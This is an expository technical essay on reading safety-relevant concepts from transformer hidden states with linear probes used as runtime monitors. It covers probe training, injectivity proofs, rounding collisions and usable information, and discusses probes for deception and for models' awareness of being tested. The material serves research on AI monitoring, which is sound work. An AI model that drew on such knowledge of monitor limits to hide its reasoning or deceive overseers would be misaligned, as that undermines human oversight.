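# Where in a neural network a limited monitor can read safety-relevant concepts

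## Layers, probes and monitors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. In doing so it computes many intermediate numbers, and some developers now check these for signs of trouble while the model runs. Google DeepMind, for instance, has equipped its Gemini models with small classifiers for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Such a classifier is often just a weighted sum of the numbers at one stage of the network. It usually works better at a later stage than at the first. This is surprising, because the network computes every later stage from the first, with no further input from the user.

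### How a transformer turns a prompt into vectors

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at a token position after a given layer is that position's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, before the model starts its answer.

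Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves content between positions. For every position it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mean of the values (after one more matrix multiplication) to the vector at the querying position. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and on the positions before it. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position alone: a matrix, a simple nonlinear function, a second matrix. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write the whole layer, minus a rescaling step, as

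h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the hidden states after layer l, and h₀ for the vectors from the table. Both lines only ever add. The hidden state after layer 20 is the original token vector plus the outputs of twenty attention parts and twenty MLPs, and this running sum is called the residual stream. What an early layer wrote stays in the sum as a term, though a later layer can write something that cancels it.

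To read hidden states, one has to choose a token position as well as a layer. The last token of "The city of Paris is in France." is the full stop. In a model like Llama, the vector at that position starts out identical to that of every other full stop, and any information about Paris reaches it later through attention. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi read the last position in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models represent truth, because that position can draw on the entire sentence. If all the sentences end in a full stop, a classifier there must start at chance before the first layer, and part of its later success comes from content that arrives from elsewhere in the prompt. Averaging over positions reduces this effect. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), and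 the simplest of the Gemini classifiers averages over all tokens.

### Linear probes and the layerwise accuracy curve

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from hidden states while the network itself stays fixed. For a concept with a yes-or-no answer, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is a hidden state from one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the probability that the concept is present.

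Training a probe takes a few hundred labelled prompts. The researcher runs the network on each, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the probe gave to the correct label). For a linear probe this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Some researchers skip the search and set w to the mean hidden state of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones.

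Tsatsos points out that a linear probe's score depends only on how far the hidden state h lies along the direction w, so moving h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The probe can therefore miss a concept that leaves a regular trace in the hidden states if that trace does not lie along a single direction.

A researcher draws a layerwise accuracy curve by training a separate probe, with its own w, at every layer on the same prompts and labels, testing each on prompts kept out of training, and plotting the scores against the layer number. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used six datasets on a model with 80 layers, which made 480 probes. The score is often the AUC rather than accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When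 Poulis and colleagues drew such curves for Llama-3.1-8B, simple statements about cities reached a nearly perfect AUC by layer 4, while equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached that level at a much later layer. To compare models of different depth, researchers often divide the layer number by the total number of layers, as *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) does.

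### From probe to monitor

A probe becomes a monitor once an operator runs it while the model is in use and acts on its score. If the score passes a threshold, the system may block the answer or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

Such a monitor has to use little compute because it runs on all the traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that Google's model interfaces for developers handle almost 32 billion tokens a minute. Monitoring a model with a second one of similar ability could double the computing cost, whereas a probe reads hidden states that already exist and adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts that arithmetic at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.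 A monitor that is to interrupt an answer halfway can use only the hidden states that the model has computed by then. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, is designed to work within this limit.

### Which concepts, and who supplies the labels

Most work on monitors for safety-relevant concepts concerns harmful requests, toxic language, false statements, deception, and a model's awareness that someone is testing it, though there is no official list of such concepts. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it is trained on, so knowing how the examples were labeled is more useful for interpreting a result than knowing the name of the concept.

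A reader can tell from the prompt alone whether a request is harmful. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which has 250 prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer and 200 that it should mostly refuse. Both groups use the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Yet when Tsatsos tried the probes on a second collection, they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, because they had partly learned to detect alarming wording rather than harm.

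Toxicity labels also depend only on text, although the model may have written that text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a separate classifier to score each response from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.5 or above as toxic. The probe read hidden states averaged over the same response. It will learn any mistakes the classifier makes as if they were correct labels.

Whether a statement is true also depends on the world. Labeling the sentence about Paris requires some geography, and Poulis and colleagues take their labels from a table of facts. But the world does not change between one prompt and the next, so the same sentence always gets the same label, and in that sense the prompt still determines it. Getting from the sentence to the label requires knowledge that the text alone does not contain, and a language model has much of that knowledge in its weights.

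A prompt may have no single correct label for what the model will do next, because models usually pick each token partly at random. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models and checked for behaviours such as refusal and flattery of the user. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced some responses with the behaviour and some without it. To label these prompts, the researchers cut a response off after each sentence, generated ten continuations and recorded how many showed the behaviour. Small differences in wording could change the result considerably. For one prompt, a response that began with "Okay" went on to comply 70% of the time, compared with 40% for one that began with "Alright". No probe at any layer can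 predict such outcomes perfectly from the prompt, because they depend partly on tokens the model has not yet picked.

An experimenter can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and sorts its answers into correct, refused and wrong. The prompt then determines the answer and therefore the label, much as it determines the label for truth. A probe that does well in this set-up may do worse on a deployed model that samples its tokens.

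A probe that recognises a behaviour may not predict it well. Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on finished answers, where the behaviour had already happened, and these were markedly worse at predicting it from the reasoning that came before. Two papers on models' awareness of being tested label it differently. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness* labels each prompt by whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) labels each run by whether the model goes on to emit a particular marker, and the best probe there reached a median AUC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. A high score on the first kind of label shows that the network represents test prompts differently from ordinary ones, but not that the model will treat them differently.

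Deception is the hardest case. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. A transcript rarely establishes that a model is doing this. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything in particular, and a model told to play a liar may simply be following instructions. Labeling such cases requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence. A published score for a "deception probe" therefore measures performance on a stand-in, such as instructed lying, which is worth examining before the score itself.

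### Measuring information in bits

Information theory has its own way to express how much a hidden state reveals about a label. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable Y before anyone has looked at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

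The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result, with 90% accuracy whichever side came up. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits about the toss. A perfectly accurate report would carry one bit, and a random one would carry none. If the perfect witness reports in a language nobody else understands, the mutual information is still one bit, because the definition assumes a listener who can work out anything the signal determines.

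If half the prompts in a probing dataset are harmful, the label has one bit of entropy, like a fair coin flip, so no hidden state can carry more than one bit of information about the label.

### The puzzle that Alain and Bengio set out in 2016

Alain and Bengio combined the two measurements in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked with image-recognition networks, before transformers existed, and trained linear probes at successive layers to predict the class of the picture. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, barely better than guessing. It was 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once along the way, and only slightly.

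Some of that fall may come from the deeper probes having more input. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer over the whole picture, which left 256 numbers to read after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Input size cannot explain all of the fall, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels each. Probe error can also fall without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, it dropped from 8% to 2% through the layers while all the weights were still random.

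By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the class than the input picture does. Alain and Bengio gave the example of a photograph of the savannah. Whether it shows a lion is at most one bit of information, which is already in the pixels, and the layers can only keep it or lose it. Yet probes can read it more easily from deeper layers, which Alain and Bengio wrote might seem like a contradiction "at first glance".

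Alain and Bengio answered with a second picture of the lion, printed as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the photograph, but a person who had only the digits would not notice the lion in time to run. The last layer of an image network feeds a linear classifier, so training pushes that layer towards a form the classifier can use. Alain and Bengio regarded the gradual improvement in the earlier layers as a by-product. They concluded that networks produce representations that are convenient to compute with, which is separate from how much information the representations contain. They had a definition of information in bits but only their probes' error rates as a measure of convenience.

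## Why no layer adds information about the prompt

The inequality that Alain and Bengio relied on has a short proof, which shows when a layer loses information and which situations the inequality does not cover.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be the prompt, Y the label, and Zₗ the whole of layer l, meaning the hidden states at every token position after that layer. In a trained model that is answering a request, each layer is a fixed function of the one before it, so Zₗ₊₁ = f(Zₗ) and nothing else enters. For a model with 32 layers it follows that

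I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(Y;Z₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Z₃₂)

Someone who has Zₗ and the model's weights can compute Zₗ₊₁ without help, so they gain nothing if they receive Zₗ₊₁ as well. To turn this into a proof, write the information in both layers together in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

I(Y;Zₗ,Zₗ₊₁) = I(Y;Zₗ) + I(Y;Zₗ₊₁|Zₗ)

I(Y;Zₗ,Zₗ₊₁) = I(Y;Zₗ₊₁) + I(Y;Zₗ|Zₗ₊₁)

The last term of the first line is zero, because Zₗ already fixes Zₗ₊₁. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

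I(Y;Zₗ) − I(Y;Zₗ₊₁) = I(Y;Zₗ|Zₗ₊₁)

The inequality holds because conditional mutual information is never negative. The right-hand side also equals the information lost at that layer, which is how much more someone who has only Zₗ₊₁ would learn about the label from Zₗ.

The loss is zero if the layer is invertible, meaning that no two possible values of Zₗ lead to the same Zₗ₊₁, because the input can then be recovered from the output. A layer can also merge some inputs without losing information about the label. Take four equally likely prompts, two harmful and two harmless, so that the label has one bit of entropy. If a layer gives the two harmful prompts identical hidden states, the label is still certain and the full bit remains. If it merges a harmful prompt with a harmless one, the prompt is equally likely to be harmful or harmless in half of all cases, and only half a bit remains. Only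 the second kind of merger removes information that a monitor for harm would need.

### From the sentence to its embeddings and back

Whether language models lose anything in this way is a separate question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that they do not. They studied BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, and labels such as a word's part of speech. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. BERT then has an inverse, and applying the data processing inequality twice gives

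I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;BERT(X)) ≥ I(Y;BERT⁻¹(BERT(X))) = I(Y;X)

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing is pointless if its aim is to measure how much information the vectors contain, because the answer is already known.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same vector. They argued that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and that two vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would coincide with probability zero. This is suggestive, but a trained network does not draw its vectors at random, and training might well favour merging sentences that call for the same answer. In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues also set aside the fact that computers store numbers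 with limited precision.

Their own measurements came out partly on the wrong side of the theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Under the assumption BERT's vector determines the word, so it cannot carry less information about the label than the fixed vector does. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT came out lower, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, although the researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The reason is that a probe only bounds mutual information from below:

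I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's cross-entropy on new examples)

The gap between the two sides measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. So probes can improve from layer to layer, raising the lower bound, while the mutual information stays flat or falls.

### Different prompts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof for transformers that generate text from left to right. If the weights are initialized randomly and trained by gradient descent, then with probability one, no two different prompts within the model's context length produce the same hidden state at the last token after the last layer. A function is injective when different inputs always give different outputs.

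Different prompts can remain distinct even though parts of a transformer merge some vectors. The rescaling step, for instance, maps a vector and its double to almost the same result. But a model only processes the vectors that prompts produce, and there are finitely many prompts of limited length, so these vectors need not include a pair that gets merged.

To prove the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts, s and s′, and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights θ:

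D(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

The prompts collide wherever D is zero. Matrix products, the exponentials in attention, the rescaling step and the usual activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside the MLPs) are all real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so D is too. Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, the set where it is zero has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So either the two prompts collide for every setting of the weights, or the settings at which they collide have no volume.

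One setting that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the layers leaves the last state as that token's vector plus its position vector. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token from that position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the colliding settings for all pairs together still have no volume, and random initial weights miss them with probability one.

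Any finite number of gradient descent steps can lead to a collision only from a set of starting weights with zero volume. One step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and it is locally invertible outside a set of zero volume, so it cannot send a region with positive volume into a set with none. Since the weights that produce collisions have zero volume, so do the weights from which one step would land on them. The same reasoning applies to each later step, including steps on small batches of data.

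von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, carries the argument over to the last-token state at each layer separately. For a given layer, either every setting of the weights produces some collision or almost none does. The vectors from the table, before the first layer, are in the first situation, since every full stop has the same one. von Strauss also points out that the argument about training does not cover some common practices, such as clipping the updates or computing them in low precision. For models trained in those ways, which will include many of the large ones, one has to look at the evidence from experiments.

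The argument also depends on the activation function. The step from "zero in a region" to "zero everywhere" fails for the older ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU is zero on half the number line but not everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up 18 language models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use real-analytic functions instead.

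Image networks like the ones Alain and Bengio probed do tend to use ReLU and narrow layers. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine such networks. In seven of them, including ResNet-50, the share of the variance in a layer's input that a linear decoder recovered fell from nearly all at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. A stronger decoder would recover more, and ResNet-50 also has connections that carry a copy of the input around its layers, so these figures overstate how much information the network as a whole loses. Still, the inequality may well be strict in image networks, which makes it more striking that probes improve with depth there.

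### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly, using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code. They compared the last-token states of all pairs, about five billion, at each layer and found no collision in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. The nearest neighbours they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed by a few blank lines at the end.

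Such a search covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so it supports the theorem but does not replace it. The growing distances also don't mean that information grows, because a reader without limits can distinguish any two states that differ at all. Hidden states also get longer with depth, and when von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states at each layer, most of the growth disappeared.

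The injectivity theorem has a practical use: an algorithm can recover the prompt from the states at all positions of one layer. Since no state depends on later tokens, the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then moves on to the second, and so on. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when trying the candidates in random order. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the computation, since the answer is unique.

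In exact arithmetic, from the first layer on, the vector at the last token alone determines the prompt, and therefore any label that the prompt determines. For such labels, the inequality becomes an equality, and the mutual information is the same at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

### Rounding and noise

Real models do not compute in exact arithmetic, but von Strauss gives a simple rule for how much error is harmless. If the two closest states in a set of prompts are a distance m apart, and every state moves by less than m/2, then all the states remain distinct. Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of δ moves a vector of d numbers by at most √d·δ/2, so any δ below m/√d keeps the states distinct. With 4,096 numbers per state and the smallest last-layer distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B,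 the rule allows steps of just under 0.01. Coarser rounding may also keep the states distinct, but the rule does not guarantee it.

In von Strauss's experiments, models running in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, produced no collisions, and neither did rounding the stored hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits created 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. This rounding used a single scale for each layer, set by the layer's largest value, so better 4-bit formats might create fewer collisions. A collision reduces a monitor's accuracy only if the two prompts have different labels. Storing the weights in 4 bits changes the function the model computes but doesn't round its output as coarsely. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with 4-bit weights and found no collisions.

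Long, repetitive prompts are the most serious exception. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. It proves that, if the effect of position fades with distance, the final states of the two get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. The difference never reaches zero, so injectivity still holds, but at some length it becomes too small for bf16 to represent. In one test, Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last element of a row of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 elements. A hint to check carefully improved the answers a good deal, which suggests that the zero was still available in the hidden states. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) calls the general tendency over-mixing and relates it to deeper models as well as longer prompts.

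On ordinary text, hiding a prompt takes a lot of noise. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added random noise to a single last-token state from the middle of a model. An attacker who knew the noise's distribution then tried to pick the matching prompt from a list of candidates. None of the 1,536 kinds of noise tested both hid the prompt moderately well and left the state moderately useful for predicting the next token. One kind hid the prompt reliably but made the state much less useful for that prediction. Noise that leaves a model useful is therefore unlikely to remove the information a monitor needs.

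### One position compared with a whole layer

The inequality holds between whole layers, but not between the vectors at a single token position in successive layers, because attention brings in information from other positions. For example, the vector at the full stop after "The city of Paris is in France" can gain information about the city in the first layer. This information is new to a monitor that reads only the last token, but the total over all positions has not grown, because the vectors for "Paris" and "France" already contained it.

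The injectivity theorem implies that all of this information arrives in the first layer, but much of it may be in digits too fine for any practical reader to detect. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to what a coarse reader would see. They ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2-1B and collected the hidden states at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained a small network to compress a state into a string of on/off units and approximately rebuild the state from them. They used the entropy of the units to estimate the entropy of the state, and this method was close to correct on artificial data with a known entropy.

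The estimated entropy at a given position rose with depth. At a given layer, it rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers. It stayed below 700 bits for vectors of 2,048 numbers. The exact entropy could not level off like this if the state identifies the whole text up to its position, because every token that is not fully predictable would add to it. The estimate covers only the part of the state that survives approximate reconstruction, and Cho and colleagues interpret its ceiling as a limited bandwidth at each layer.

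A state can be more useful for a task even when it has lower entropy. When Cho and colleagues put solved examples of sentiment classification before a review, adding more examples improved the model's accuracy but lowered the entropy of its last state. Their explanation is that the examples suppress information irrelevant to the task. Entropy measures all the variation between prompts, most of which is unrelated to the label.

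### Sampled tokens and fixed weights

A model's answer takes many passes through the network. Within one pass, each layer is a fixed function of the one before. Between passes, the model usually picks a token at random from a list of probabilities, and that token becomes part of the next input. The list itself contains no randomness, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the injectivity proof extends to it, so that different prompts almost surely give different lists. The random pick does add information. If the model in Kortukov and colleagues' example chose "Okay" and "Alright" half the time each, with compliance rates of 70% and 40%, the choice would carry about 0.07 bits about compliance that were not in the prompt. The inequality then applies to the next pass, whose input is the prompt and the tokens so far.

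The knowledge stored in the weights does not add information either, even when a hidden state reflects where Paris is. Mutual information describes how two quantities vary together over a set of prompts, and the weights are the same for all of them. A constant has no entropy, so it shares no information with anything. The definition also assumes a reader who already knows which label goes with which prompt. Such a reader can tell from the sentence alone whether it is true, without the network's knowledge of geography.

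A person who does not know where Paris is can learn it from a language model. That person is uncertain about the world, but the formula only covers uncertainty about which prompt the model received. If we also treated the weights as unknown, the hidden states could give information beyond the prompt, because training has made the weights depend on facts about the world. For a monitor on one particular model, the weights are known, and the model uses them to do computation that the monitor would otherwise have to do itself.

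### Reading several layers at once

Reading layers 5, 10 and 20 together gives a monitor no more mutual information than reading layer 5 alone, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*. They work on robots, where a small module turns the hidden states of a model that processes images and text into movements, but the proof applies to any chain of deterministic layers. Layer 5 determines layers 10 and 20, so the three together cannot contain more information than layer 5 does. They cannot contain less either, because they include layer 5. The proof requires whole layers. For vectors at a single position, the same result depends on injectivity, and at limited precision a later layer can add information.

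Ranking layers by mutual information would therefore always put the first layer at the top, possibly tied with others, and the prompt itself above or level with it. Liu and colleagues write the inequality between successive layers as strict, but it should allow equality, because an injective layer loses no information. Their experiments do not fit such a ranking. They trained a separate robot controller on each layer of three models, for two sets of tasks, and the best layer was never the first or the last. For a Qwen model with 28 layers, the best was layer 3 on one set of tasks, with 77% success against 56% at the last layer, and layer 16 on the other.

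Combining layers did better than the earliest layer in the combination in 28 of 54 cases. Liu and colleagues regard the other 26 as consistent with their theorem, but one would also expect an even split if the theorem had no bearing on success rates. They acknowledge that combining layers may make information easier to decode without adding any.

The paper also estimates mutual information at each layer by training a small network to match hidden states with the robot's actions. The result is a lower bound, like the one from a probe. It rose and fell with depth, which the true value cannot do, and in five of six settings it followed the success rates closely, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.94. The estimate was useful because it missed information in much the same way as the controllers did. Both depended on what a small trained network could find in the hidden states.

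Pimentel and colleagues had already called for a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted. They knew of no attempt at one, except possibly a paper they mention in a footnote, in which Xu and colleagues introduced V-information that same year.

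## The information a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader who can compute anything. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) keeps the structure of the definition but limits the reader to a chosen set of functions. The resulting quantity, V-information, can rise from one layer to the next, and ordinary probes estimate it.

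### From a set of functions to a number of bits

Xu and colleagues call the set of permitted functions a predictive family, V. Each function f in V takes an input x, such as a hidden state, and gives every possible label y a probability, written f[x](y). Each function must also return label probabilities, written f[∅], when there is no input. If the reader is a linear probe on one layer, V contains one function for every choice of weights w and bias b.

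The family V must meet one condition, called optional ignorance. If a function in V can return some probabilities, V must also contain a function that always returns them, whatever the input and even with no input. A linear probe meets the condition because setting w to zero makes its prediction depend only on b. The condition ensures that an input can't make the reader's best predictions worse, because the reader can ignore it.

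The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that functions in V can reach when they see the input, and the V-entropy is the lowest they can reach without it:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

Here E is the average over prompts and labels, and inf is the lowest value over all f in V, including a value that they only approach. V-information is the difference:

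I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V can return any constant probability, the V-entropy of Y equals its ordinary entropy H(Y). V-information then lies between zero and the mutual information, and adding functions to V can only raise it. The notation has an arrow because V-information can differ by direction, while mutual information is the same both ways. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring their product, so a reader restricted to fast algorithms can learn more about the product from the primes than about the primes from the product.

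Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with intercepted messages encrypted with RSA, a public-key cipher. A reader with unlimited time could decrypt them, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with, say, a message's topic as the plain text does. But if V is a set of functions for classifying ordinary text, the V-information about the topic is close to zero for the encrypted text and well above zero for the plain text. Decryption therefore increases V-information, even though it is a deterministic step that adds no mutual information.

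Two familiar measures are special cases. If V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. For a numerical label, such as a harm score, let V contain normal distributions with variance ½ whose mean ŷ is a linear function of the input. In natural logarithms, the loss is then (y − ŷ)² plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = Var(Y) − Var(Y − Ŷ) = R² · Var(Y)

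R² is the share of the variance that a linear regression explains, so a plot of R² against depth shows V-information on a different scale. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this scale to measure how much a text adds to a forecast. It subtracts the R² with the past values alone from the R² with both the text and the past values.

### Estimating V-information with a probe

Training a probe means searching for the best function in V. To estimate V-information, one trains the probe on some prompts, measures its cross-entropy on others, and subtracts that cross-entropy from the entropy of the label. If half the prompts are harmful, the label's entropy is 1 bit, so a held-out cross-entropy of 0.35 bits gives an estimate of 0.65 bits. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that standard probing experiments already do this when they report cross-entropy.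 Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, define usable information as this difference.

No function in V can have an expected loss below the V-entropy, so apart from the chance error of a finite test set

H(Y) − (held-out cross-entropy) ≤ I_V(Z→Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

The middle term separates two reasons a probe may recover less than the mutual information. The search may have missed the best function in V, or even the best function in V may be unable to decode the label. More training data helps only with the first problem.

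The loss has to come from held-out prompts. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and only 400 training prompts can fit almost any labels perfectly. If the labels came from coin flips, the estimate from its training loss would be a full bit of information, when the true amount is zero.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error, for an estimate that uses the same N examples to choose the function and to measure its loss. If every log f[x](y) lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate is off by at most

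4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reader's log-probabilities can match N random signs. It is larger for more flexible readers and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bound guarantees that the estimate converges if the reader is not too flexible. Mutual information estimators tend to have no such useful guarantee when the input has thousands of dimensions.

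At the size of most probing datasets, however, the bound is too loose to be of much use. With 1,000 examples, 90% confidence, and a reader that never gives any label a probability below 0.7% (so that B is 5 in natural logarithms), the second term alone is 1.1 bits, although a balanced yes-or-no label contains only one bit. With 100,000 examples, the term falls to 0.11 bits. For datasets of a few hundred prompts, a separate test set is a much better safeguard than the theorem.

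Kleinman and colleagues used their estimate of usable information to follow two facts through a small network. The input was a checkerboard of red and green squares with two targets, one red and one green. The targets were placed on the left and right in random order, and the network had to choose the side whose target matched the board's dominant colour. After training, its last layer had about one bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the dominant colour, though the network needs the colour to find the side. Anyone monitoring the colour decision would have to read an earlier layer. The estimate alone doesn't show whether the last layer had lost the colour or only made it hard to read.

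### A worked example with three coin flips

The checkerboard task combines two binary facts, the dominant colour and the order of the targets, and knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the correct side. The simplest rule of this kind is XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Let x₁, x₂ and z be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the label be y = x₁ XOR x₂. A small network transforms them as follows, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero:

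Layer 0: (x₁, x₂, z)

Layer 1: (u, v, z), with u = relu(x₁ + x₂) and v = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Layer 2: (q, z), with q = y XOR z

Each layer determines y, so its mutual information with y is one bit. Layer 1 gives the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) the same values, but both inputs have the same label, so merging them loses no information about y.

What can a linear probe do at layer 0? Fix z, and let s(x₁,x₂) be the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability. Because s is linear,

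s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

The two inputs on the left have label 0 and the two on the right have label 1. A perfect probe would need negative scores on the left and positive scores on the right, which would make the two sides unequal. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four inputs right. The score x₁ + x₂ − ½ gets three right, so the best linear accuracy is 75%.

For the V-information, write g(s) = log₂(1 + eˢ). The cross-entropy is g(s) for an input with label 0 and g(−s) for one with label 1. The function g is convex, so its average over the four inputs is at least its value at the average of the four arguments:

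average loss ≥ g([s(0,0) + s(1,1) − s(0,1) − s(1,0)] / 4) = g(0) = 1 bit

This holds for either value of z. A probe with all its weights at zero has a cross-entropy loss of exactly one bit, which is the entropy of the label, so the linear V-information at layer 0 is zero.

At layer 1, u is 0, 1, 1, 2 and v is 0, 0, 0, 1 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), so y = u − 2v. A probe with the score k(u − 2v − ½) classifies all four inputs correctly, and its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)). The loss is 0.00007 bits at k = 20 and approaches zero as k grows, so the linear V-information is one bit.

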